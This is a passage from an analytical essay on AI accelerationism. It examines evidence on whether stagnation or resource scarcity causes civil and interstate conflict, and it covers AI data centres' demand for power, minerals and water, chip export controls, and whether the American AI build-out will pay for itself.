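In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, a comment on the paper, Ciccone (2011) argued that the result depended on how Miguel and colleagues measured rainfall. They used the change from one year to the next, which can be negative because the second year was dry or because the first was unusually wet. Ciccone found that conflict came two years after wet years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that drought makes people fight. He also found no link between conflict and rainfall in newer data. In *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth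 and Civil Conflict*, Miguel and Satyanath had already replied to a 2010 version of his criticism, blaming his results on incorrect computer code and outdated conflict data.

Other economists have used world prices instead of rain. A country that mainly exports coffee gets richer when the price of coffee rises, and it usually has little influence over that price. Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, found that changes in export prices had no effect on whether new conflicts started, even when the changes were large and the country was already at high risk. Rising prices seemed to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly.

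Ciccone (2025) reanalyzed the same data, which cover 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* and reached the opposite conclusion. Bazzi and Blattman had weighted each product by its recent share of a country's exports. If farmers give up a crop because they expect conflict, its weight falls, and the price index changes even if prices don't. Ciccone kept the weights fixed and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices, about the size of a typical swing, reduced the chance of a new civil war by about 30 percent.

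The source of the income seems to matter as well. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) pooled the results of 46 natural experiments and found no effect of commodity prices on average. But higher crop prices tended to reduce conflict, while higher oil prices increased it. Crops need many workers, so a higher price gives potential fighters better alternatives to fighting. Oil employs few people, and a higher price makes the state, or a pipeline, more worth seizing. The crop result is less certain than the oil result because it weakens when the analysis allows the true effect to differ from study to study. Still, the findings suggest that growth can make violence more likely when it creates few jobs and concentrates wealth.

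An accelerationist can reasonably conclude from all this that sudden losses of income sometimes cause wars in poor farming countries. The explanation fits rich countries less well. Unemployed Germans get benefits and have a decent chance of finding another job, so a militia would have to offer much more than a meal to recruit them, and it would face a capable police force. Miguel and colleagues did find that the effect was no weaker in the richer countries of their sample, but these were still poor by European standards. In 2009, output fell by about 5 percent or more in Germany, Italy and Japan, and none of them came close to civil war.

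Slower AI would also be a smaller shock, reducing growth by a fraction of a percentage point in most forecasts rather than by 5 points in one year. Even if the African estimate applied everywhere, a 0.3-point drop in growth would raise the yearly risk of conflict by only about 0.7 percentage points.

### Rich countries that stopped growing

Japan is a better guide to what happens when a rich country stagnates. Its economy has grown by less than 1 percent a year on average since the early 1990s, and real wages have barely risen. Yet its murder rate is among the lowest in the world, and recorded crime fell by about 80 percent between 2002 and 2021, although it has risen somewhat since. Japan also got through the kind of dispute that Thiel's argument suggests should turn people against each other. In 2004, the government decided to raise pension contributions gradually to 18.3 percent of wages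 and to let pensions rise more slowly than before. This left both workers and retirees worse off, but neither group protested in large numbers.

Friedman's predictions about tolerance fit Japan somewhat better, but not consistently. The number of foreign residents has more than tripled since 1990, so the country became more open to immigration during its long stagnation. But in July 2025, after prices had risen faster than wages for three years, a party with the slogan "Japanese First" won 14 seats in the upper house. Japan's stagnation may also have been fairly mild, since unemployment never went above about 5.5 percent.

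Jobs have been hard to find in Italy, and its output per person was about the same in 2019 as in 2000. In 2018, half of its voters chose one of two populist parties. But Italy's worst political terrorism was in the 1970s, when its economy grew by more than 3 percent a year, and very little such violence has returned.

Greece shows that absolute decline can turn people against each other. Between 2008 and 2013 its output fell by about a quarter, and unemployment passed 27 percent. Golden Dawn, a neo-Nazi party whose members attacked migrants and murdered a left-wing musician, entered parliament in 2012. By 2019 it had lost all its seats, and in 2020 a court convicted its leaders of running a criminal organisation. Greek democracy survived a far deeper slump than any that forecasters associate with slower AI, but people suffered badly, and some died, before the courts dealt with the party.

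These three countries suggest that rich countries usually respond to stagnation with angrier elections and tighter immigration rules, which are bad but far from collapse. Three cases can't prove that stagnation is harmless, though, and all three countries had welfare states, while the European ones also had help or pressure from their neighbours. The United States grew faster than Japan and most of Europe over the same decades, but that did not prevent a mob from storming the Capitol in January 2021.

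### When fast AI creates the losers

The American case fits Friedman's argument, which is about whether growth reaches most people. In his lecture he noted that the American economy had grown by 2.6 percent a year over the previous five years while more than half of Americans became poorer. He warned that this could produce the same hostility as stagnation. Lorenzo thinks unemployment and the fear of it explain Friedman's examples better than growth does. If either is right, AI could produce high growth and bitter politics at the same time.

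Suppose workers start with 60 percent of national income, and the economy grows by 4 percent a year for ten years because AI takes over much of their work. If their share falls to 40 percent, their total income ends up slightly lower than at the start, even though the economy is 48 percent larger. If the economy had instead grown by 1.7 percent a year and their share had stayed the same, their income would have risen by about 18 percent. Most workers would be right to feel that the owners of AI had gained at their expense.

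Britain went through something similar during the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by almost half between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about an eighth. From 1811, textile workers known as Luddites smashed the machines that threatened their livelihoods. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected districts. Wages rose strongly after 1840, but many of the people who had lost their trades had died by then.

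Thiel, who opposes the Luddites, has an answer to this. He told the Salient that a society with Luddites is in some ways healthier than one without them, because they are a sign that people are building machines that replace labour. Accelerationists can add that growth creates a surplus that could compensate the losers, which a stagnant economy lacks. In the example, the fast-growing economy ends up a quarter larger than the slow one, so a government could give workers everything they would have had with slow growth and still leave the owners far richer.

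This reply is correct about what is possible, but it relies on the government to tax the winners and pay the losers. Thiel's argument assumes that politics can't divide a stagnant income peacefully, so he would need to explain why it would do better when a small and newly powerful group has most of the gains. One reason is that people give up part of a windfall more readily than part of what they already have. But the owners of AI might use their wealth to block the tax. Friedman wants governments to promote more growth than markets deliver, but says it makes no sense to do so through policies that undermine fairness and opportunity.

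Mass displacement by AI is still a forecast. Nine in ten of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed said that AI had not affected employment at their firms. If mass displacement does come, the number of layoffs will depend heavily on its speed. In an occupation where people work for 40 years, about 2.5 percent retire each year. If AI eliminates a fifth of the jobs over ten years, retirement alone can absorb the loss. If it does so in two years, only about 5 percent will have retired, and another 15 percent of the workforce will lose their jobs. A slower pace would prevent those layoffs, but it would still leave fewer openings for young people who had hoped to replace the retirees.

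## Whether scarcity drives states to fight, and what AI itself consumes

The last step in the accelerationist argument is that states short of oil, metals or food will fight each other for them, which could happen even if scarcity doesn't cause conflict within countries. Thiel gives the premise for this in *Zero to One*, his 2014 book about start-ups. He divides progress into globalisation, which spreads methods that already work, and technology, which creates new ones. He argues that if China doubled its energy production with existing methods, it would also double its air pollution, and that if every Indian household lived as Americans do, the result would be an environmental catastrophe. He concludes that "in a world of scarce resources, globalization without new technology is unsustainable".

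China generated about 80 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2014. Its carbon dioxide emissions rose, but fine-particle pollution in its cities fell by more than a third. Thiel was right that better technology could let a country produce more energy without more smog. But that technology, mainly solar panels, gas boilers and filters on coal plants, owed little to AI, and the government had to force factories and households to use some of it.

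That passage is about pollution and living standards rather than war. Thiel wrote more directly about conflict in a 2011 essay, which Ngo and Nixon quote in their collection of his statements. He argued that the unsolved energy problems of the 1970s had grown into a general commodity shock, larger than the price spikes of the two world wars. He also argued that runaway food prices had played the main part in the Arab Spring uprisings, and noted that oil cost more, after inflation, than in the crisis of 1979–80. By 2025 the real price of oil had fallen by more than half, partly because American companies had learned to extract it from shale. Thiel thought such innovation was missing, but it was already under way when he wrote and did not need AI.

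### Malthus, Simon and a bet on five metals

In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that population grows exponentially but the food supply only linearly, so hunger must eventually limit the population. Later Malthusians applied the argument to oil and metals. The economist Julian Simon replied that shortages tend to correct themselves, because higher prices give people a reason to find more of a material, use less of it or invent a substitute. Andreessen's manifesto lists Simon among its "patron saints".

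The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to exhaust the planet's resources. In 1980, Simon challenged him to bet on the prices of any materials he liked. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, with $200 on each. If the five together cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

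Simon had some luck with the decade he bet on. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), each man would have won about half the time if they had repeated the bet in every decade since 1900. The longer record favours Simon more, since the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel as in 1900, at real prices that have not changed dramatically. The result also depends heavily on the starting year. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* finds that in 2024 only copper and chromium cost more than in 1980, but only copper and nickel cost less than in 1900. Supply has therefore kept up with a huge rise in demand, but metals have not become steadily cheaper.

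Metal prices are a poor guide to the risk of war, though. A material can be cheap on the world market and still be unavailable to a country whose supplier refuses to sell. Prices also do little to protect clean air or a stable climate, which nobody sells. Ehrlich later offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends that included temperature and fish catches. Simon declined, and he would have lost on most of them.

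Simon's argument also weakens the case for speeding up AI, because prices drew out new supplies for most of a century before anyone had useful AI. A stagnant economy also needs fewer new supplies. Japan burns about 40 percent less oil than it did in the mid-1990s because of slow growth, a shrinking population and more efficient cars. The third and fourth steps of the accelerationist argument therefore partly conflict, since slow growth leaves people with less to share but also holds down their country's demand for the resources it might otherwise fight over.

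### When scarcity makes a deposit worth seizing

*A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2011) analyzes when scarcity should make war more tempting. In its model, one country owns a finite resource and another has to buy it. In each period, the buyer decides how much to spend on arms and whether to invade. An invasion captures part of the remaining resource and destroys the rest. A better-armed invader captures a larger share.

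The result depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity stays constant and sales shrink in step with the stock, then:

value of what is left = original value × (share of stock left)^(1 − 1/elasticity)

With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the stock quadruples the price, so the remaining half is worth twice as much as the whole stock was. With an elasticity of 2, the price rises by only 41 percent, and the remaining half is worth less than the original stock. The last column of the table adds a substitute that anyone can buy at twice the resource's starting price, which caps the resource's price at that level.

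| Share of stock left | Value if elasticity is 2 | Value if elasticity is 0.5 | Value if elasticity is 0.5 and a substitute exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 71 | 200 | 100 |
| 25% | 50 | 400 | 50 |

In one version of the model, where several buyers compete for the same resource, spending on arms is proportional to these values. Spending also rises with the number of rivals. With the same stock per buyer, each of four buyers spends 50% more on arms than each of two.

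Demand for oil is inelastic enough to raise the risk of war. The estimates that Acemoglu and colleagues cite put its elasticity between 0.01 and 0.1 in the short run, and higher but still below 1 in the long run. Competition among oil companies adds to the risk, because each company ignores how its own pumping affects the buying country's incentive to invade. Companies that expect to lose their fields in a war pump faster, which brings the war closer. The government of the country that owns the oil can sometimes prevent war by slowing extraction. But it can't commit to fair prices in future, so the buying country keeps arming to get good terms. If arming costs too much, the buying country may prefer to fight a single war instead.

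The economists' main example is the War of the Pacific, which Chile fought against Bolivia and Peru from 1879 to 1884. Chile and Bolivia had largely ignored an old boundary question in the Atacama desert until the area's guano and nitrates became valuable for fertiliser and explosives. British farmers, who were among the main customers, did not want to switch to other fertilisers when the price rose. After Chile won, its government drew about half its revenue from nitrates until the First World War. The case fits the theory well, but the economists chose it as an illustration, so it cannot show how often such wars happen.

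In 1913, German factories began using nitrogen from the air to make ammonia, a substitute for Chilean nitrates. Within about twenty years, Chile's nitrate industry had collapsed, and no country now has reason to invade the Atacama for fertiliser. But synthetic ammonia also supplied Germany's explosives after a British blockade cut off Chilean nitrates in 1914, and helped the country fight on for four years.

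AI might produce similar substitutes, such as batteries without cobalt or magnets without rare earths. Acemoglu and colleagues mention nuclear and green power as possible replacements for oil but do not analyse their effects. By the logic of the table, a substitute could help even before it goes on sale, since a government gains little by conquering a deposit that will soon lose its value. But the substitute has to be cheap enough, and governments have to believe in it. A promising laboratory material will not reassure a government that expects to run out of fuel soon.

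### Oil near borders, and wars for oil

If states fight over oil, they should fight more often when it is easy to reach. *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars* (Caselli, Morelli and Rohner, 2013; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2015) tested this using the distance from oilfields to borders. Oil near a border should be easier to seize than oil deep inside a country, because an army that advances far stretches its supply lines and gives the defender more chances to stop it.

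They measured these distances for pairs of neighbouring countries and compared them with the conflicts between each pair since the Second World War. When only one country had oil and it lay very near the border, conflict was three to four times as likely as when neither had any. When the oil was far from the border, the risk was not significantly higher than when neither had any. If both countries had oil, the risk rose with the difference between their oil's distances from the border, because the country whose oil was farther away had more to gain from a war and less to lose.

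Old conflicts may have determined where the borders run, so Caselli and colleagues repeated the analysis for pairs of countries where people discovered the oil only after the border existed, and for winding borders that probably follow rivers or mountains. The result held. They also allowed for some countries being more warlike. This is good evidence that oil affects where countries clash, but most of the clashes are much smaller than wars. The risk may also be small even after tripling. If neighbours without oil clash in 2 percent of years, neighbours with oil at the border would clash in 6 to 8 percent.

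In *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars* (2020), Emily Meierding summarizes her book *The Oil Wars Myth*. Meierding, a political scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, counted 180 conflicts between 1912 and 2010 over territory that had oil or gas, or that people thought had some. They ranged from jets straying across a border to the two world wars. In about 20 cases, countries fought mainly to get the oil, but these "oil spats" were short and mostly without deaths, and none grew into a larger war. She found no major war that a country had started to take oil.

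Her explanation is that such wars aren't worth fighting. The invader has to conquer the territory, which may wreck the wells, and then occupy it despite a hostile population. Other countries may impose sanctions or send troops, as they did after Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990. Many governments also need foreign companies to run their oilfields, and those companies may stay away.

Meierding's conclusion depends on judgements about motives, and Iraq is the hardest case for her. She accepts that Saddam Hussein wanted to stop Kuwait from pumping so much oil, which was lowering the price and deepening Iraq's debt crisis. But she argues that his larger motive was fear of the United States, which he wrongly believed had engineered the crisis. Even on her account, oil revenue was part of what he feared losing. She also acknowledges that Germany and Japan launched major campaigns to get oil in 1941–42,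 but only because they needed it for wars they had already begun.

Her findings are compatible with those of Caselli and colleagues, because countries can skirmish often over oil without fighting major wars. Both sets of findings count against the accelerationist account, in which scarcity pushes a declining country into full-scale conflict. But a skirmish can escalate, and two countries that want to control the same sea or strait may fight over it regardless of the resources beneath it.

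### The fear of losing access

Japan ran short of oil in 1941, when the world had plenty, because the United States, which supplied most of its imports, stopped selling to it. In *When Trade Leads to War* (2022), Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, builds a general theory from cases like this. He argues that dependence on trade keeps a great power cautious as long as its leaders expect the trade to continue. If they expect rivals to cut them off, they foresee economic and then military decline, and may decide to fight while they still can.

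On this account, Japan cooperated with other powers for most of the period from 1880 to 1930 because it was getting richer through trade. It grew more aggressive in the 1930s as France, Britain and the United States closed their markets. But its conquests gave those countries reasons to restrict trade further, so Japan partly caused the loss of trade it expected. A reviewer for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum on the history of foreign relations, agrees with Copeland's earlier book that leaders worry about future trade, but has doubts about his theory and research design.

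In August 2022, Copeland applied the theory to Taiwan, which then supplied more than 90 percent of China's high-tech chips. He warned that Chinese leaders might decide to take Taiwan if they expected Washington to cut off the supply, and he advised the Biden administration to reassure them. Two months later, the administration barred China from buying the most advanced AI chips. China has not invaded Taiwan. It has invested in its own chip industry, restricted mineral exports and rented computing power abroad. This is evidence against a simple version of the theory, but it isn't decisive, because China never lost access to most kinds of chips. Copeland also said China had reasons for restraint, since an invasion would bring sanctions and might destroy the chip factories.

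Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that an invader can pump oil from a captured oilfield but could not keep the captured factories of TSMC, Taiwan's main chipmaker, running. TSMC needs printing machines from the Dutch company ASML, lenses and lasers from Germany, design software mostly from the United States and chemicals from Japan. ASML and TSMC can reportedly also disable the most advanced printing machines remotely.

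Cutting China off could therefore make war more likely, because China would have less to lose. Pham and Scholten think broad export controls raise the risk by pushing China to become self-sufficient, and that efforts to bring the whole industry to America raise it by giving the United States less reason to defend Taiwan. They admit that someone who expects a war soon might reasonably prefer the immediate advantage in technology. Their argument assumes that China would mainly want the chips. A government that wanted Taiwan for national reasons, or to deprive America of its chips, might accept the loss of the factories.

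A country that fell behind in AI could end up in the position Copeland considers dangerous, where it depends on a rival and expects to lose access. But the danger would come from the rival's restrictions, which governments often impose because they see AI as a race. Assured access to foreign models and chips might therefore reduce the risk of conflict as much as faster development at home would.

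### Electricity, chips, minerals and water

Accelerating AI also uses up some of the resources that countries compete for. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises 32 member governments, estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, a little under 2 percent of the world total. In November 2026 it projected that, under governments' stated policies, they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, about as much as Japan uses now. AI facilities account for roughly three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

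That is an increase of about 100 terawatt-hours a year, only around a tenth of recent growth in world demand. Factories, air conditioners and electric cars together add far more. But data centres cluster in a few places, and a single large one can use as much power as a city. According to the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and developers will not build all of them. The IEA also expects that delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging will limit growth.

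AI can make things scarcer for everyone else, and computer memory is one example. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's working memory for computers. AI chips use a stacked kind that takes about three times as much silicon for each unit of storage, so a factory that switches to it produces much less memory overall. In December 2025, as demand from AI data centres grew, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers to supply larger customers.

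Clancy and Naugle point out that these inputs take different amounts of time to expand. A country may have plenty of AI chips but too little electricity or cooling water to run them, and by the time it has built the power stations it may be short of something else. They expect AI capacity to grow quickly at first, then level off as a country reaches these limits, unless it can get more of the scarce inputs from abroad. A rival could slow that growth by targeting the scarcest input, and Iran has already attacked data centres with drones.

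Data centres need less of the world's minerals than headlines suggest. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that their demand in 2030 would equal about 2 percent of current supply for copper, 3 percent for rare earths and more than a tenth for gallium, a metal used in power electronics and some chips. Fortune reported in January 2026 that S&P Global had called a coming copper shortage a "systemic risk" to the economy. The price of copper rose 45.6 percent in 2025, to nearly $12,600 a tonne, according to Interactive Brokers, which linked the rise to fears of new tariffs as well as demand from power grids, data centres, electric cars and defence. Data centres' share of the copper market is too small for them to be the main cause of that rise.

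Gallium is different because China refines nearly all of it. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains enough gallium to supply the world many times over, but other countries stopped extracting it when Chinese producers undercut them. This kind of scarcity comes from having one supplier, and faster AI would not remove it unless somebody also built refineries elsewhere.

Water use is also mostly a local problem. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water for cooling in 2023, roughly a thousandth of what the country's public water systems withdrew. The power stations that supplied them consumed about 12 times as much. These amounts are small for the United States as a whole, but a data centre can seriously strain the water supply of a desert town that relies on one aquifer.

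### Disputes already under way

Governments have mostly competed for these inputs through trade rules. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. But US policy has not been consistent. Pham and Scholten report that the Trump administration lifted limits on chip-design software in July 2025, eased the rules for Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026 and later cleared its sale to about ten Chinese companies.

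Chinese companies had also got around the controls by renting chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips abroad. Losing that access would put a company further behind without shutting it out of AI, but it could also convince Beijing that foreign computing power is never safe to rely on.

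China has used minerals in the same way. It restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and of several rare earths in April 2025. In October 2025 it claimed the right to license some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended those rules a month later as part of a truce with the United States. Each country can now hurt the other's AI industry, so both have reason to avoid escalation and to become less dependent on the other.

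A 2010 dispute suggests how such pressure tends to play out. After a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese patrol vessels near disputed islands, Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months, and prices rose severalfold. Japan paid for new supplies from Australia, recycled more and designed magnets that needed less of the scarcest metals. Over the following decade, it cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. Simon's mechanism worked even against a hostile supplier, although Japan needed public money and many years, and still depends heavily on China.

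Members of the American-led Pax Silica partnership are attempting the same as a group. They want supply chains, from minerals to finished data centres, that don't depend on suppliers they distrust. Such supply chains would protect them against an embargo, and spreading production among allies resembles what Pham and Scholten recommend. But if the partnership also shuts China out of the market for advanced chips, China will have less to lose from breaking with its members.

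Within countries, disputes over data centres are about electricity bills, noise and water. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States, pays power stations to be ready when needed. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $333 for 2027–28, and PJM's independent monitor blames data centres for much of the increase. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a planned data centre after residents objected to its use of water and power. The developer continued the project outside the city limits with a design that needed much less water for cooling. Such designs usually need more electricity, so they can solve a local water shortage but worsen a power shortage.

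### Whether AI relieves scarcity sooner than it adds to it

If the IEA's projection is right, data centres will use about 515 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2025. To offset that, AI would have to reduce all other electricity use by about 1.6 percent, which looks feasible. The IEA's *Energy and AI* estimated that existing AI applications, such as tuning factories and buildings to waste less energy, could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 percent by 2035 if widely adopted. But it found no sign that adoption was on course to become that wide. As with productivity, much of the available benefit depends on using current tools, while much of the new demand for power comes from the race to build more capacity.

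More efficient chips will not necessarily reduce AI's consumption, because demand for computing may be elastic. Suppose new chips cut the electricity and cost of each task by 90 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, people would run about 32 times as many tasks and use more than three times as much electricity. That might be worth it if the tasks were valuable, but it would not leave more power for anyone else.

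Physical shortages take longer to relieve. New copper mines often need more than 15 years from discovery to production, and most of that time goes on permits, finance and construction. KoBold Metals, a company that uses AI to explore for minerals, is developing a large copper deposit in Zambia and hopes to start production in the early 2030s. A better model might shorten the search for deposits, but people would still have to build the mines and persuade residents to move. Before 2030, AI will therefore probably add more to demand for power and materials than it takes away. After that, the balance could change if AI makes solar cells, batteries or nuclear plants much cheaper, as accelerationists hope.

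Even abundance might not bring peace. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that very capable AI could largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. But they also expect it to shift the balance of power quickly and make that balance harder to judge. Historians since Thucydides have blamed such shifts for wars. Two countries with unlimited cheap energy could still fight because one feared the other would soon dominate it.

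A slower build-out would ease the pressure on grids but postpone any relief that AI brings. If data centres took seven years instead of five to reach 1,000 terawatt-hours, they would add about 74 terawatt-hours of demand a year rather than 103. Utilities would have two more years to install power lines and transformers, and households would face less competition for electricity in the meantime.

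## Whether the American AI build-out will pay off

The build-out will probably add to scarcity before it relieves any, so the case for hurrying depends heavily on the accelerationists' fifth step, that acceleration pays for itself. In the United States, private companies bear most of the risk that it won't. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) estimates that they plan to spend $720 to $740 billion for the year and thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Some of this money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The research firm CreditSights, cited in Goswami's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), attributes about three quarters of such spending to AI.

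Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects American companies to complete 183 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2032. He estimates that investment from 2025 to 2032, including work on later projects, will total $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. The country's canal, railway, electrification, highway and telecoms booms all took smaller shares of the economy.

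### What counts as AI revenue

Companies can recover this money only from people who use AI. Suppose a customer pays Anthropic $10, Anthropic pays a cloud company $6 of that for computing, and the cloud company pays a chipmaker $4. The three companies report $20 of revenue in total, but the customer paid only $10. Most of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in its latest quarter is therefore part of the cost of the build-out, and is weak evidence about the return.

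Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to 中财网's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026), which attributes part of the gap to different ways of booking sales made through cloud providers. At that rate, the two companies' combined revenue would be about $108 billion a year. In August, You and Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) cited an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market.

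That figure leaves out some of the benefit, because Google and Meta also use AI chips to rank search results and choose advertisements, and they record the income as advertising revenue. But the figure includes payments by start-ups that are spending their investors' money and may not last.

Companies often quote a "run rate", which extends recent sales over a full year. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November. The company calculates it by adding subscription income to a projection of customers' future usage, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). The projection can be wrong because customers who pay by use can cut back at any time. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from such customers, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

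### The payback on one gigawatt

A data centre earns money for years, so whether it can cover its costs over its life is a fairer test of the build-out than comparing $200 billion of revenue with $730 billion of spending. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a campus drawing one gigawatt costs about $41 billion, of which $27.3 billion goes on computing equipment and $13.7 billion on buildings and power supply.

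An investor who wants a return of r a year on an asset that lasts n years needs a level yearly payment, like a mortgage instalment:

yearly payment = cost of asset × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Suppose the investor wants 10 percent. Google's accounts assume that servers last six years and data centres between seven and 40, so take six years for the equipment and 20 for the buildings. The payments are then $6.3 billion and $1.6 billion. Electricity at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $0.6 billion a year, and another $0.9 billion might cover staff, repairs, insurance and local taxes. The campus therefore has to earn $9.4 billion a year. Its income is:

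yearly revenue = number of chips × 8,760 hours × share of hours rented × price per chip-hour

A gigawatt can power about 450,000 of Nvidia's recent chips. If customers rent them 80 percent of the time at $4 an hour each, the campus earns $12.6 billion a year, which is $3.2 billion more than it needs. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Revenue, $bn a year | Cost including 10% return, $bn a year | Surplus, $bn a year |
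|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 9.4 | +3.2 |
| Running costs double | 12.6 | 10.9 | +1.7 |
| Equipment lasts three years | 12.6 | 14.1 | −1.5 |
| Customers rent 40% of the hours | 6.3 | 9.4 | −3.1 |
| Price falls to $2 | 6.3 | 9.4 | −3.1 |
| Price rises to $8 | 25.2 | 9.4 | +15.8 |

Running costs matter least. The campus breaks even at a rent of about $3 an hour, and current rents for new chips are far above that. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200 chip and $10.85 for the B300 in late November. These prices are rough, because surveys of the same chip can differ widely. In October, the older H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions but was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

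Customers who commit for longer pay much less. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, found that contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 billion a year per gigawatt, while five-year contracts bring in $9.7 to $18.7 billion. If the equipment has to pay for itself within five years, a one-gigawatt campus needs $10.3 billion a year, so the cheapest five-year contract falls slightly short and the most expensive is very profitable. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, used the short-term figure when he said in October that a gigawatt could earn $40 billion a year.

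Buyers get part of the discount in return for giving sellers certainty, and some of the long contracts were signed before the latest price rises. But the gap also suggests that buyers and sellers expect rents to fall. A rent of $40 billion that fell by 40 percent every year would average about $18 billion over five years, close to the most expensive of the long contracts.

The dispute over how long chips last is also largely about rent. Chips rarely wear out. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) cites a computing centre that replaced fewer than 1 percent of its chips a year, and notes that Google retired one model only after nine years. Owners usually stop using old chips because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. In the example, running a chip costs about 50 cents per rented hour, so the owner would keep it on at any rent above that. A chip that "lasts three years" is one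 whose rent falls below its running cost after three years.

So far, rents for old chips have risen. On Nvidia's November earnings call, its finance chief Colette Kress said that customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price. She added that B300 rents had risen by more than 60 percent since the chip's launch (王 and 谭, 2026, *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租*). Nvidia profits when people believe this, but the H100's price four years after its introduction also supports it.

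These high rents reflect a shortage that may not last until 2030. If the campus starts by charging $5 an hour, its owner still earns 10 percent if rents fall by 20 percent a year, but not if they fall by 30 percent. In a glut, rents could drop much faster, because owners would rather accept 60 cents an hour than switch the chips off. Whether the campus makes a profit therefore depends on rents in three to six years, when the data centres now under construction will be competing for customers.

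### How much users would have to pay

The same method gives a rough revenue target for the industry. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent more than $400 billion in 2025 and will spend more than $800 billion in 2026, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. Another trillion in 2027 would bring the three-year total to $2.2 trillion, of which about $1.65 trillion would be for AI. If every $41 billion has to earn $9.4 billion a year, the owners of the computers need about $380 billion a year. Model companies also have to pay for researchers, sales staff and other expenses, so perhaps two thirds of what users pay reaches the owners. Users would then have to spend about $570 billion a year, nearly three times what they spend now.

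The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to calculations by You and Bye. Few industries could triple their sales even in a couple of years. Revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, You and Bye point out, because more people would adopt them. On these figures, the building done up to 2027 could well pay off.

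At $9.4 billion per gigawatt, the full 183-gigawatt build-out would have to earn $1.7 trillion a year. If AI raised American GDP by only 1 percent, as CBO assumes for 2036, the gain would be about $320 billion a year at the economy's current size, and American users could not sensibly pay five times that for computing. Foreign customers could cover some of the difference, but investors financing the later stages are in effect betting that AI will raise productivity far more than the low forecasts suggest.

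### Why companies may overbuild knowingly

Goswami, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, argues that each company's decision can be rational even if all of them together build too much. He compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Falling behind in AI could destroy a company, while spending too much only costs it money. The invented profits below, in billions of dollars, show how this difference leads to overbuilding.

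| A company's own choice | Its profit if its rival builds modestly | Its profit if its rival builds heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Build modestly | +30 | −50 |
| Build heavily | +40 | −10 |

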